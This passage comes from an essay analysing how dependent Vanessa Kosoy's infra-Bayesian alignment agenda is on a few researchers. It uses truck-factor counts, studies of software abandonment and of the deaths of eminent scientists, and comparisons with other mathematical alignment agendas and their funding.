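Avelino and colleagues applied the method to 133 popular GitHub projects. The Linux kernel had the highest truck factor, at 57. The truck factor was 1 for 34% of the projects and 2 for another 31%, so a low number is normal even for successful software.

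The truck factor depends heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, a program that installs other programs on Macs, has thousands of short installation recipes from outside contributors. Its truck factor is 250 with the recipes included and 2 without them. Avelino and colleagues also asked developers whether their project would be in trouble if it lost the people the method had identified. Developers gave a clear answer for 57 projects, and for 30 of those they agreed at least partly. Most of the others said somebody else could take over.

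The method is still in use. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) applies a version of it, with a different measure of expertise, to study how AI-generated code affects such estimates.

### Counting every post

LessWrong's topic page on infra-Bayesianism listed 69 posts in May 2026. Each post can stand in for a file, but posts have no comparable record of small changes, so everyone named on a post counts as an author.

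Appel wrote 12 of the posts alone, Gelb 9, Kosoy 7 and Matolcsi 4. Nine posts have more than one author, so each of these would still have an author if one person left. Appel and Kosoy co-wrote the 2020 introduction and the announcement of the paper on robust decisions, and Appel wrote *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* with Parker and Garrod. Szücs wrote two posts alone and co-wrote two more, one on infra-Bayesian logic and one announcing the online course.

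| Author removed | Posts with this author's name | Posts with no author left | Share of 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appel | 15 | 12 | 17% |
| Gelb | 9 | 21 | 30% |
| Kosoy | 9 | 30 | 43% |
| Matolcsi | 4 | 34 | 49% |
| Szücs | 4 | 36 | 52% |

The truck factor is 5, which is larger than the core team. Two of the five, Matolcsi and Szücs, have already moved on to other things. Gelb's nine posts, which are the five parts of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* and their proofs, mostly teach existing material.

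The number is also sensitive to how posts are counted. After the method removes four people, 34 of the 69 posts have no remaining author, so leaving out two marginal posts by other people would lower the result to 4. Several posts are marginal enough to leave out, including a general essay about the history of rationalism. On the other hand, 11 of the 69 posts contain proofs for another post. If each is merged with the post it supports, 58 posts remain and the result rises to at least 8. As with Homebrew, small contributions from many people can make a project look safer than it is.

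### Counting only new results

On a fairly strict reading, 28 of the 69 posts contain new definitions or theorems, or the proofs that go with them. The other 41 are guides, interviews, reviews and announcements, along with the 2023 status report, whose main purpose is to describe the programme, and the last part of Gelb's sequence.

Merging the proofs with their main posts leaves 20 works. Seven papers that are not on the topic page bring the total to 27. Five of the seven appear on the bibliography page *Vanessa Kosoy*, including a 2019 paper about learning to avoid traps with some help. The other two are Pathak and Kosoy's paper on robust bandits and the SPAR trainees' paper.

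| Names on the work | Works |
|---|---|
| Appel, without Kosoy | 7 |
| Kosoy alone | 6 |
| Appel and Kosoy | 2 |
| Kosoy with Cataltepe or Pathak | 2 |
| Neither Kosoy nor Appel | 10 |

Kosoy wrote or co-wrote 10 of the 27 works, and Appel 9. Without Kosoy, 6 works (22%) would have no remaining author. Without Appel as well, the total would rise to 15 (56%), adding the 7 Appel wrote alone and the 2 they wrote together. That is more than half of the works, so the truck factor is 2.

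This second count also requires some judgement, because six of the excluded posts are borderline. They include Matolcsi's argument about the monotonicity principle and a comparison of infra-Bayesian beliefs with causal models. Counting all six would raise the truck factor to at least 3, and the third person removed would be Szücs, who has left.

The two counts differ because explaining or criticising a theory takes different skills from extending it. An interview with Kosoy adds a post with Filan's name on it, but it doesn't mean that Filan could lead the research. The second count is closer to what a bus factor is meant to measure, but it still errs on the high side, because proving one theorem about haggling or quantum mechanics doesn't prepare someone to run the whole programme.

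### What names on a paper leave out

The names can also be misleading about who had the ideas. According to the 2020 introduction, signed Diffractor and Vanessa, Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, Appel wrote everything up and completed the proof sketches, and the sequence would not exist without either of them. But the next two posts, which contain the main definitions and theorems, have only Appel's name on them. Conversely, the topic page lists only Kosoy for infra-Bayesian physicalism, which AXRP credits to both of them.

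Sharing the credit for these posts would not change the truck factor, but crediting each work only to the person who had its main idea might. Kosoy would then have 10 of the 27 works, namely her own 6, the 2 posts from 2020, Gabor's post on haggling and the paper on string machines. If she also had the main idea for 4 of the others, removing her alone would leave more than half of the works without an author, and the truck factor would be 1. The 8 plausible candidates are Appel's 5 later posts, the 2 papers Kosoy wrote with Appel and the one she wrote with Pathak. It isn't public who had the main idea for each, so 1 and 2 are both reasonable estimates of the truck factor.

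The work Appel did in 2020 may also have become easier to replace. AI can now turn a proof sketch into a full proof, and if it can do this reliably for the LTA, the agenda depends more on whoever writes the sketches.

A count of published work also misses unpublished ideas and results. One developer told Avelino and colleagues that the truck factor is mostly about losing institutional memory, and that no automatic method can measure this unless all of a project's communication is public. Kosoy prefers not to publish ideas without theorems, so many of her ideas probably exist only in notes and conversations. She also once mentioned an unpublished theorem, according to which almost any guarantee someone might want from an agent can be expressed in infra-Bayesian form. Other results are available only in the 2020 posts, in obsolete notation.

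A successor would have the list of 18 research directions from the 2023 report. They would find it much harder to learn which approaches Kosoy had tried and abandoned, because mathematicians rarely publish failed attempts. They would also need to know why she expects some directions to matter more than others. The report gives part of her reasoning, but she has probably revised some of it since, and a successor who follows an outdated list could lose years.

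Teaching helps with this, even though the second count doesn't include it. When Avelino and colleagues asked what protects a project against the loss of its main developers, documentation was the most common answer, with 36 mentions against 15 for an active community. Gelb's sequence and Kosoy's lectures would save a new leader a lot of time, though they don't produce one. A written account of abandoned approaches might save even more.

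Dependence on one person can also discourage people from joining. In 1994, a member of the Python mailing list reported from a meeting that the main objection to using the programming language was its dependence on its creator, Guido van Rossum. The companies wanted to know whether Python would survive without him. A mathematician about to spend most of a year on the LTA's reading list has the same reason to worry, and each person who leaves the agenda makes the next less likely to join. Python eventually attracted a large community and stopped depending on one person, so a project can escape this problem, but Python was useful to many people while it still depended on van Rossum.

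### How often software projects survive

*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) used the same greedy method to identify the core developers of 1,932 popular projects. In 315 of these projects, every core developer had left at some point, and 128 of those (41%) survived because new core developers took over.

One new core developer was enough in 86% of the surviving projects, and nearly two thirds of the new arrivals became core developers within a year of the loss. In about half of the surviving projects, everyone who took over had contributed before, while the rest depended at least partly on newcomers.

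Less popular projects do much worse. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study with 36,464 projects, requiring only 20 stars (roughly, bookmarks from users) and 10 contributors. About 90% had lost their whole core team at least once, and only 27% of those attracted a new core developer. Most depended on a single core developer, and 70% of the projects that lost their team first did so within three years. In the first study, surviving projects were younger than the others when they lost their team, but in the second they were older, so the LTA's age is weak evidence of its chances.

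The first study counts a developer as gone if their last change came at least a year before the project's latest one. For about 18% of core developers, this rule would have been wrong at least once, because they came back after a longer break. It would work even worse for mathematics, where proving a theorem can easily take more than a year. The last of the 27 works with Appel's name on it is from April 2025, and Pathak and Kosoy's paper on robust bandits came out in October 2026, so the rule would treat Appel as having left. But the CORAL grant request, in which Kosoy lists Appel as half of the team, is probably more recent than April 2025.

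Encouragingly, one person can be enough to rescue a project. The LTA has a few plausible candidates among its past contributors, such as Ogren, who changed the definitions of physicalism, and Pathak, who has worked on one of the agenda's central problems. Nobody would need permission to continue the work, since anyone can publish a theorem about credal sets. By contrast, several of the new software developers had trouble getting access to the project's code after its owners had disappeared.

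However, the most common reason developers gave for taking over, mentioned by 17 of the 32 who answered this question, was that they were already using the software. Someone whose product depends on a program has to fix its bugs or replace it. Hardly anyone depends on infra-Bayesianism in this way. The trainees who programmed infra-Bayesian agents are perhaps the closest to users, but their work would not break if research on the theory stopped. A successor would have to care about the agenda for its own sake and find a salary, and the record of ALTER's prize and job openings suggests that such people are rare.

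### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Evidence from science may be more relevant than evidence from software, because theorems don't need maintenance. Economists have studied the deaths of scientists because those who leave a field by choice may do so when it is already declining. A death, particularly a sudden one, is much less likely to be connected with the state of the research.

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) identified 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active, and followed 5,267 pairs of these scientists and their surviving co-authors. Adjusted for journal quality, the survivors published 5 to 8% less than similar researchers whose eminent co-authors were still alive, and their output did not recover.

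The loss depended mostly on how close a co-author's ideas were to the dead scientist's. The quarter of co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the dead scientist's lost roughly another 12%. Working in the same institution made no clear difference. The loss was also no larger when the dead scientist had been well connected to grant committees. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that part of the scientist's field "dies along with him" and that the survivors had lost a source of ideas.

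This study covered only co-authors. A later paper, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), covered everyone working on the same topics. It identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while active and compared 3,076 small subfields where they had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists had not died. After a death, the scientist's past collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more.

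Collaborators wrote only about 11% of the papers to begin with, so the increase among non-collaborators outweighs their decline. Out of every 100 papers, the collaborators' 11 fall to about 9, and the other 89 rise to about 97. The total of 106 is a 6% increase, close to the 5.2% that Azoulay and colleagues estimated directly, though their estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

Most of the additional papers came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. These papers were unusually likely to be highly cited, and they drew on different literature. The number of papers citing nothing from the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number citing earlier work from it hardly changed.

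Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Consistent with this, the increase was about 13% in subfields that lost one of the more highly cited scientists and about 4%, too small to distinguish from zero, in the others. The eminent scientists do not seem to have used their power to keep others out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the main American panels for medical research grants, and another three edited journals.

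### A loss of knowledge or an opening

These studies suggest that after its founder's departure, the LTA might lose ideas that nobody else has, or outsiders might arrive with better ones. Both happened in the life sciences, but to different people, and the balance depended on how many outsiders there were.

The LTA has very few contributors who have not worked or studied with Kosoy. Her name is on 10 of the 27 works above, and people who had worked or studied with her wrote at least 14 of the other 17. If the percentages from Azoulay and colleagues applied to a field where such people wrote 82 of every 100 papers, those 82 would fall to 65 and the other 18 would rise to about 20, so the total would fall by 15% instead of rising by 5%. This leaves out the largest loss, Kosoy's own work, because Azoulay and colleagues excluded the eminent scientists' own papers from their counts. The percentages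 also mean very little at this scale, since an 8.6% increase on three works is about a quarter of a paper.

The reason outsiders moved in probably doesn't apply here either. A life scientist with thousands of citations and millions of dollars in grants may well intimidate potential rivals. Academically, Kosoy is a doctoral student, and she has spent years asking people to join, so few learning theorists are likely to be staying away out of deference to her.

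Newcomers also seemed less willing to enter subfields where researchers work on closely related topics and cite each other heavily. By one measure, the increase from outsiders was about 7% in the more coherent subfields and 22% in the less coherent ones, although such differences were not statistically significant. The LTA has its own vocabulary and a long reading list, so it would be among the most coherent. Azoulay and colleagues advise against applying their results to sciences organised differently, and mention pure mathematics, with its very small teams, as a contrast.

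A founder can also leave for reasons other than death. Kosoy could take another job and still answer questions, or spend her last year on the agenda writing down what she knows. This may not help much. In the life sciences, about half of the 452 scientists died after a long illness, which gave some of them time to choose and prepare successors, yet the main results were similar for sudden and expected deaths. But few seriously ill people can spend a year on a handover, so a planned departure might still go better.

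The expectation that knowledge would be lost fits the LTA better overall, but it fits some parts more than others. Academic learning theorists are already interested in robust bandits and online learning, and Kosoy's papers on these topics are written for them. Others, such as Foster and colleagues, can continue this work and might do it better with their own methods. Infra-Bayesian physicalism and metacognitive agents have no such audience. They are also closer to the agenda's purpose, because they concern what an AI should value and how it can avoid irreversible mistakes. If Kosoy and Appel both stopped, research on agents that can't fully describe their world would probably continue under other names, but without the parts meant to show that such an agent is aligned.

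## What happened to comparable agendas

Four other mathematical programmes in alignment began with one person or a very small group. Scott Garrabrant developed a theory of causation and time at MIRI. John Wentworth asks why different minds end up with similar concepts. Tamsin Leake tried to specify in pure mathematics a goal that a very powerful AI could safely pursue. Daniel Murfet applied singular learning theory, an existing branch of statistics, to neural networks.

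Only Murfet's programme became large, and four cases are not enough to establish why. People have heard of these agendas because their founders published and attracted some attention, so any agenda that failed quietly is missing from the comparison. Murfet's programme also differed from the others in several ways at once, including its subject, which is the kind of AI that companies build.

### Finite factored sets and MIRI's team

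Garrabrant's Cartesian frames (2020) use a table to describe an agent. Each row is something the agent could do, each column is a way the rest of the world could be, and each cell holds the result. A theorist can compare different ways of dividing the same world into an agent and its surroundings. The full theory uses category theory.

Garrabrant's next theory, finite factored sets, needs much less. AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) explains the motivation with chess, where a player's move depends on a guess about the opponent's reply, and the reply depends on the move. Garrabrant wanted to model such loops without first assuming what a belief or an agent is.

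A small example shows what the theory can do. Suppose two variables, X and Y, can each be 0 or 1, with these probabilities:

| X | Y | Do they differ? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 1% |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 81% |
| 1 | 1 | No | 9% |

X and Y are strongly related, but a causal graph with only these two variables can't show which comes first. But X and Y differ 90% of the time whether X is 0 or 1, so X is independent of whether they differ. The natural explanation is that one process sets X and another sets whether Y differs from it. In that case, the two together determine Y, so X comes before Y.

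A finite factored set makes this precise by assigning coordinates to the possible worlds, so that every combination of coordinate values picks out exactly one world. The history of a variable is the smallest set of coordinates that determines it, and X comes before Y if X's history is part of Y's. The four worlds above have three possible pairs of yes-or-no coordinates: X and Y, X and the third column, or Y and the third column. Only the pair of X and the third column explains the independence as more than a coincidence.

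A newcomer can check all of this with arithmetic. The best starting point for most readers is probably *Finite Factored Sets*, the transcript of a talk by Garrabrant, which opens with a short piece of combinatorics. Magdalena Wache published an illustrated introduction in 2022, then co-wrote *Factored space models* (2024) with Garrabrant, Matthias Georg Mayer, Leon Lang, Sam Eisenstat and Holger Dell. The paper extends the approach to variables at different levels of abstraction, such as the temperature of a gas and the positions of its molecules, which causal graphs handle badly. Hardly any of the people who wrote guides to infra-Bayesianism went on to extend that theory, as Wache did with Garrabrant's.

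MIRI paid Garrabrant and several colleagues as its agent foundations team until the end of June 2024. According to MIRI (2024), Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such research would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus or letting it raise its own money as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. The same newsletter reports that OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team after both of the team's leaders left, so an agenda may not outlast its founders even at a rich employer.

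The researchers lost research time as well as income because of the split. *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), posted in August, says that Demski had been out of a job for over a month, and that MIRI's decision process, followed by grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's newsletter (MIRI, 2024) had at first wanted to campaign against the decision but came to think that the team would do better in an organisation that believed in its work. No such organisation emerged. The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied for money on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received relatively little, and the researchers continued to apply for funding separately.

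Some of the research has continued. *Factored space models* came out about six months after the split, though much of the work on it probably predates the split. The 2025 survey of the field still lists Demski's research on self-modifying agents. But there is no longer a team that a newcomer could join instead of depending on one founder. The LTA faces the same risk, since its funders could also decide that there is too little time left for theory.

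### Natural abstractions

Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a box. Collisions amplify any uncertainty about the molecules, so after a short time any observer, whether a human, an alien or a superintelligence, can predict the gas's behaviour only from its energy, volume and number of molecules. Wentworth hopes many concepts are natural in this sense, because people could then look inside an AI, find a concept they recognise and use it to specify what the AI should aim for. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he described the wider goal as understanding agency, with examples ranging from bacteria to financial markets.

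The main mathematical result so far concerns natural latents. A latent is a quantity that someone infers rather than observes directly, such as the temperature of a gas. It is natural, roughly, if it meets two conditions:

- Once an observer knows it, different parts of the system give no further information about each other.
- An observer can work it out from any one of those parts.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a concept that meets both conditions for the two halves of a box of gas. Bob can work out his concept from either half. If Alice's concept left any doubt about Bob's, looking at one half would settle it and so reveal something about the other half, which the first condition rules out. So Alice's concept determines Bob's, and by the same argument Bob's determines hers. *Natural Latents* (2025), by Wentworth and David Lorell, shows that the conditions are both necessary and sufficient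 for this kind of guarantee. Alice and Bob still have to find out which of their words refer to which latents.

The natural abstractions argument requires some probability and information theory but no topology or functional analysis. Newcomers have had more trouble checking the early results than following them. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) gives formal proofs of several of these results, and also criticises the agenda's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, written while its author was learning the material, still had to fill gaps in Wentworth and Lorell's writing. Readers of infra-Bayesianism had plenty of proofs but wanted to know what they were for.

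Wentworth has mentored scholars at MATS, but his regular co-author is Lorell. The survey's entry on *Natural abstractions* estimates that the agenda has between one and ten full-time people. It also names Eisenstat, whose theory of condensation is a separate attempt to describe concepts mathematically, and lists *Factored space models* among the agenda's outputs. Lang helped write both that paper and the critique of Wentworth. A few people can evidently contribute to more than one of these agendas, which is harder when an agenda has its own vocabulary and requires a year of reading.

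Wentworth and Lorell are both still working on their agenda, but they have partly moved on from natural latents, their best result. In *The Plan* (2025), their yearly update, they write that natural latents took up most of 2023 and 2024 and that their main focus is now the next "foothold", which they have not found. Natural latents may indicate which quantities belong in a high-level law, such as the pressure and temperature of a gas, but give little information about the law that connects them. Wentworth and Lorell also want to know why so many technical diagrams are string diagrams, a topic also on Kosoy's 2025 project list.

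One reader who commented on the update thought that Wentworth and Lorell had generalised too quickly from a few examples. This reader argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds work, so they may not be natural concepts for an AI. Another estimated that 10,000 people in history had contributed at least as much as Wentworth and Lorell to the understanding of concepts, and expected that most of the work remained to be done. The first reader strongly disagreed with that estimate and rated Wentworth's writing on the philosophy of alignment very highly. The doubts were mostly about whether this was the right mathematics, so more mentoring would not have removed them.

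### QACI and Orthogonal

Leake's proposal is called QACI, for question-answer counterfactual interval. A user receives a question on a computer, thinks about it for a fixed time, such as a week, and saves an answer. The AI has to find this episode in a mathematical model of the world, replace the question with another, and work out what the user would have answered. The new question can ask what a powerful AI should aim for, and if a week is too short, the imagined user can pass notes to another imagined week. The AI then pursues whatever goal results. Kosoy's Physicalist Superimitation also has the AI locate its user in a model of the universe.

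*Formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, by Leake and Julia Persson, turns this into formulas. The reader has to follow how they assign probabilities to entire universes, locate a piece of data inside one, and define what it means to change only that data. When one reader asked whether a certain step was like a dot product of functions, the reply was that it was, but with distributions over states of the world, and that the question was not entirely clear. Readers of infra-Bayesianism had a similar problem, but it was more extreme here because almost nobody except Leake and Persson could explain the work.

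Leake founded an organisation, Orthogonal, in 2023 to pursue the agenda. Leake's announcement, *Orthogonal*, says that several promising researchers intended to work full time and that several more were considering it. Leake asked potential recruits to study the agenda and hoped to run a fellowship if Orthogonal raised enough money. The organisation also thought it reasonable to make posts unlisted by default, so that people could find them only through a link. This is an understandable precaution for people who worry about speeding up AI, but it makes recruitment harder.

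Leake promised to keep *The QACI alignment plan*, an index of the research, up to date. In March 2026, Leake's donation page for Orthogonal still carried the founding text, including the hope of a fellowship. Apparently, nobody has announced that Orthogonal has closed, but neither Leake nor anyone else has published recent results on QACI. The work may have stopped, or it may be continuing in private. An outsider who wanted to take it over would have little to work from besides the posts from 2023.

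### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory as part of mathematical statistics and published a textbook on it long before anyone proposed using it for alignment. AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) describes it as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to cover deep neural networks.

Older statistical theory measures a model's complexity by counting its parameters. This works badly for neural networks, in which many settings of the parameters produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its error is *a*² + *b*². The settings with an error below a small number ε form a disc, and if ε becomes 100 times smaller, so does the disc's area. If *b* makes no difference and the error is just *a*², the settings form a strip, which becomes only 10 times narrower. The area is proportional to ε in the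 first case and to ε^(1/2) in the second. These exponents, 1 and ½, are the learning coefficients. The second model counts as simpler because its coefficient is lower, although both models have two parameters.

The coefficient affects what a Bayesian learner will prefer. After *n* examples, the learner favours the solution with the lowest value of roughly

*n* × error + learning coefficient × ln *n*

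Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.10 and a coefficient of 5, while a complicated one has an error of 0.09 and a coefficient of 20. The learner uses the simple solution until about 14,000 examples, then switches to the complicated one. Murfet and his colleagues therefore look for distinct stages in the training of real networks, which might show when a model acquires a new ability or flaw.

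An experimenter can estimate a learning coefficient without the algebraic geometry needed to prove Watanabe's theorems, by nudging a trained network's parameters at random and measuring how quickly the error rises. Someone who can train a network can do this with existing software in their first weeks and learn the theory later.

When Timaeus announced its founding in October 2023, it credited the agenda to Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, and said it wanted to bring established scientists into alignment through concrete projects, conferences, retreats and hackathons. In its first progress report, Timaeus listed the main uncertainties, including whether anyone could estimate the theory's central quantities in large models and whether the theory's predictions held there. In a version of the report posted elsewhere, it credited the early papers to its own staff,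 its research assistants, a group at Melbourne and some independent researchers. The paper on estimating learning coefficients had four authors, three of them at the university, including the first author, doctoral student Edmund Lau.

According to a summary on Murfet's forum page, by the end of 2024 Timaeus had confirmed key predictions in a series of papers and applied its methods to models with billions of parameters. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, an interview with Filan (2024), Hoogland said that a refined version of the coefficient had helped find a previously unknown circuit (a group of components that do one job together) in a language model.

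The theory has limits even here. One commenter on *The Plan* pointed out that the theory describes a learner that compares all possible settings, whereas real training takes small steps from its current settings. Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all of them are in place. By the commenter's rough argument, the number of steps needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of parts. If training can assemble it from useful pieces of at most 50 parts each, the number of steps grows exponentially only with the size of the pieces. Which solutions a network learns may therefore depend on the path training takes as well as on the solutions themselves. Wentworth and Lorell nevertheless consider the theory, or something like it, a necessary tool for their agenda.

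Murfet later gave up his tenured post to become head of research at Timaeus. In June 2026, he and Timaeus's other leaders joined researchers from AISI's alignment team to found Resolution, a non-profit that aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. (It launched as Sequent, but *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* announced the new name two weeks later because a start-up was already called Sequent.) Resolution reports in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $108 million of the grant is a base and the other $52 million depends on its hiring and computing needs. The total is about 400 times what CORAL reported spending in a year, and Resolution secured it within six weeks of the first conversation.

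Murfet's programme has continued after he left the university, but nobody knows how it would do without him. By contrast, other people were able to take Watanabe's mathematics from the literature and use it for a purpose of their own.

### What an agenda without experiments could copy

The LTA could also use a textbook, though only for part of its theory. Watanabe's theory had settled before Timaeus began, so guides to it did not go out of date while people were writing them. Some of the LTA has also settled, such as the results on bandits with credal sets, and a short textbook on those would probably stay current. Physicalism is a worse candidate because Ogren changed its central definitions as recently as 2025.

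University support seems the most useful thing to copy, and it doesn't require experiments. A university can pay a doctoral student for several years to learn a subject, and the student gets a degree even if the agenda fails. This removes much of the risk that ALTER prize contestants took. Kosoy is at the Technion, but as a student, while Murfet was a tenured professor with colleagues and students around him. A professor of learning theory who took up one of the agenda's questions could help the agenda more than another round of short fellowships would.

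Experiments are the hardest part to copy. In singular learning theory, they gave newcomers something to do early on and addressed outsiders' main doubt, which was whether the theory applied to the models people use. The agents that SPAR trainees programmed give newcomers to the LTA similar early work. A newcomer can change such an agent, measure its regret and see within a day where the calculation becomes too slow. But success in a toy world does little to answer Matolcsi's doubt that real AI systems will resemble ideal agents. Testing this would require comparing the theory's predictions with the behaviour of trained networks, for example by checking whether networks that do well against unpredictable opponents plan for the worst case within some set of possibilities. LTA researchers have not yet tried to make many such predictions.

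Small exact examples could help bring in new researchers. Garrabrant's theory has no experiments on neural networks either, but anyone can list four worlds and test a conjecture on them. The urn example is a similar small case for infra-Bayesian updating. A collection of such cases, with open questions a computer could check, would let people find out whether they enjoy the subject before spending months on measure theory, though it would not convince anyone that the subject matters for AI.

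### How growth changed the aims

Timaeus originally set out to make fundamental breakthroughs in alignment using deep ideas from mathematics and the sciences. Resolution still fits that description, but singular learning theory now has a smaller place in it. Resolution's founders say the theory might supply the "knobs", meaning when and how to influence a model during training, but not the right settings. For those they look to other research, such as methods in which AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) had still presented the theory as a possible science of AI, comparable to the science that made steam engines safe. Treating it as one bet among several is more modest and probably more realistic.

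The policy on newcomers changed more. Timaeus wanted to help people from other sciences move into alignment. Resolution plans to hire experienced researchers and, for now, nobody who needs substantial mentoring. Its founders acknowledge that this may reduce opportunities for early-career researchers. They also say the shortage of experienced researchers is one of the bottlenecks to spending the available money. Their account supports Kosoy's diagnosis for the field as a whole, but Resolution also makes her position harder, because it pays well above non-profit and academic norms and may want the same mathematicians.

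Resolution could also help. It lists agent foundations as a promising area, and its research directors will have substantial autonomy over their direction and hiring. An agenda built by one person might fit there without losing its character, and newcomers would have colleagues outside the agenda and some prospect of another job if the agenda failed.

### Ways in that do not depend on one mentor

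PIBBSS and Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, ran a six-week residency in London from January 5 to February 13, 2026. According to PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026*, the residency was mainly for doctoral students and postdocs in mathematics, physics and theoretical computer science, and paid between $6,000 and $15,000 depending on seniority. Each resident would start from what they already knew, work with a mentor, and finish with a research proposal. Iliad would then help them apply to several funders for another 6 to 24 months of funding.

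The residency therefore pays newcomers to develop the kind of concrete plan that ALTER wanted to see before hiring anyone. Residents can choose among many agendas, so someone who loses faith in one doesn't have to leave the field. The organisers had not promised anyone a job afterwards, so the main measure of the residency's success is how many residents found funding. There is no public count yet.

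The residency's 35 suggested topics include much of what this section discusses, such as causality, abstraction, and simplicity and degeneracy, which is close to singular learning theory. The organisers marked 20 topics, including these three, as more developed, and some of the 20 had existing teams to join. Metacognition and selection theorems, which are closer to the LTA, are also listed but not marked, so a resident who chose them would have had to do more of the groundwork alone.

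PrincInt also advertised two-year postdoctoral positions with the Fields Institute, a mathematics institute in Toronto, paying 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year. Two years is long enough to work through the LTA's reading list and then prove a result. But the positions are for the mathematics of interpretability, such as the geometry of how networks learn, so they suit Murfet's agenda far better than Kosoy's.

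Shared programmes like these reduce a founder's load only if other people can supervise the topic. A growing number of people can supervise work on singular learning theory. Besides Kosoy, probably only Appel and perhaps Pathak could supervise work on the LTA.
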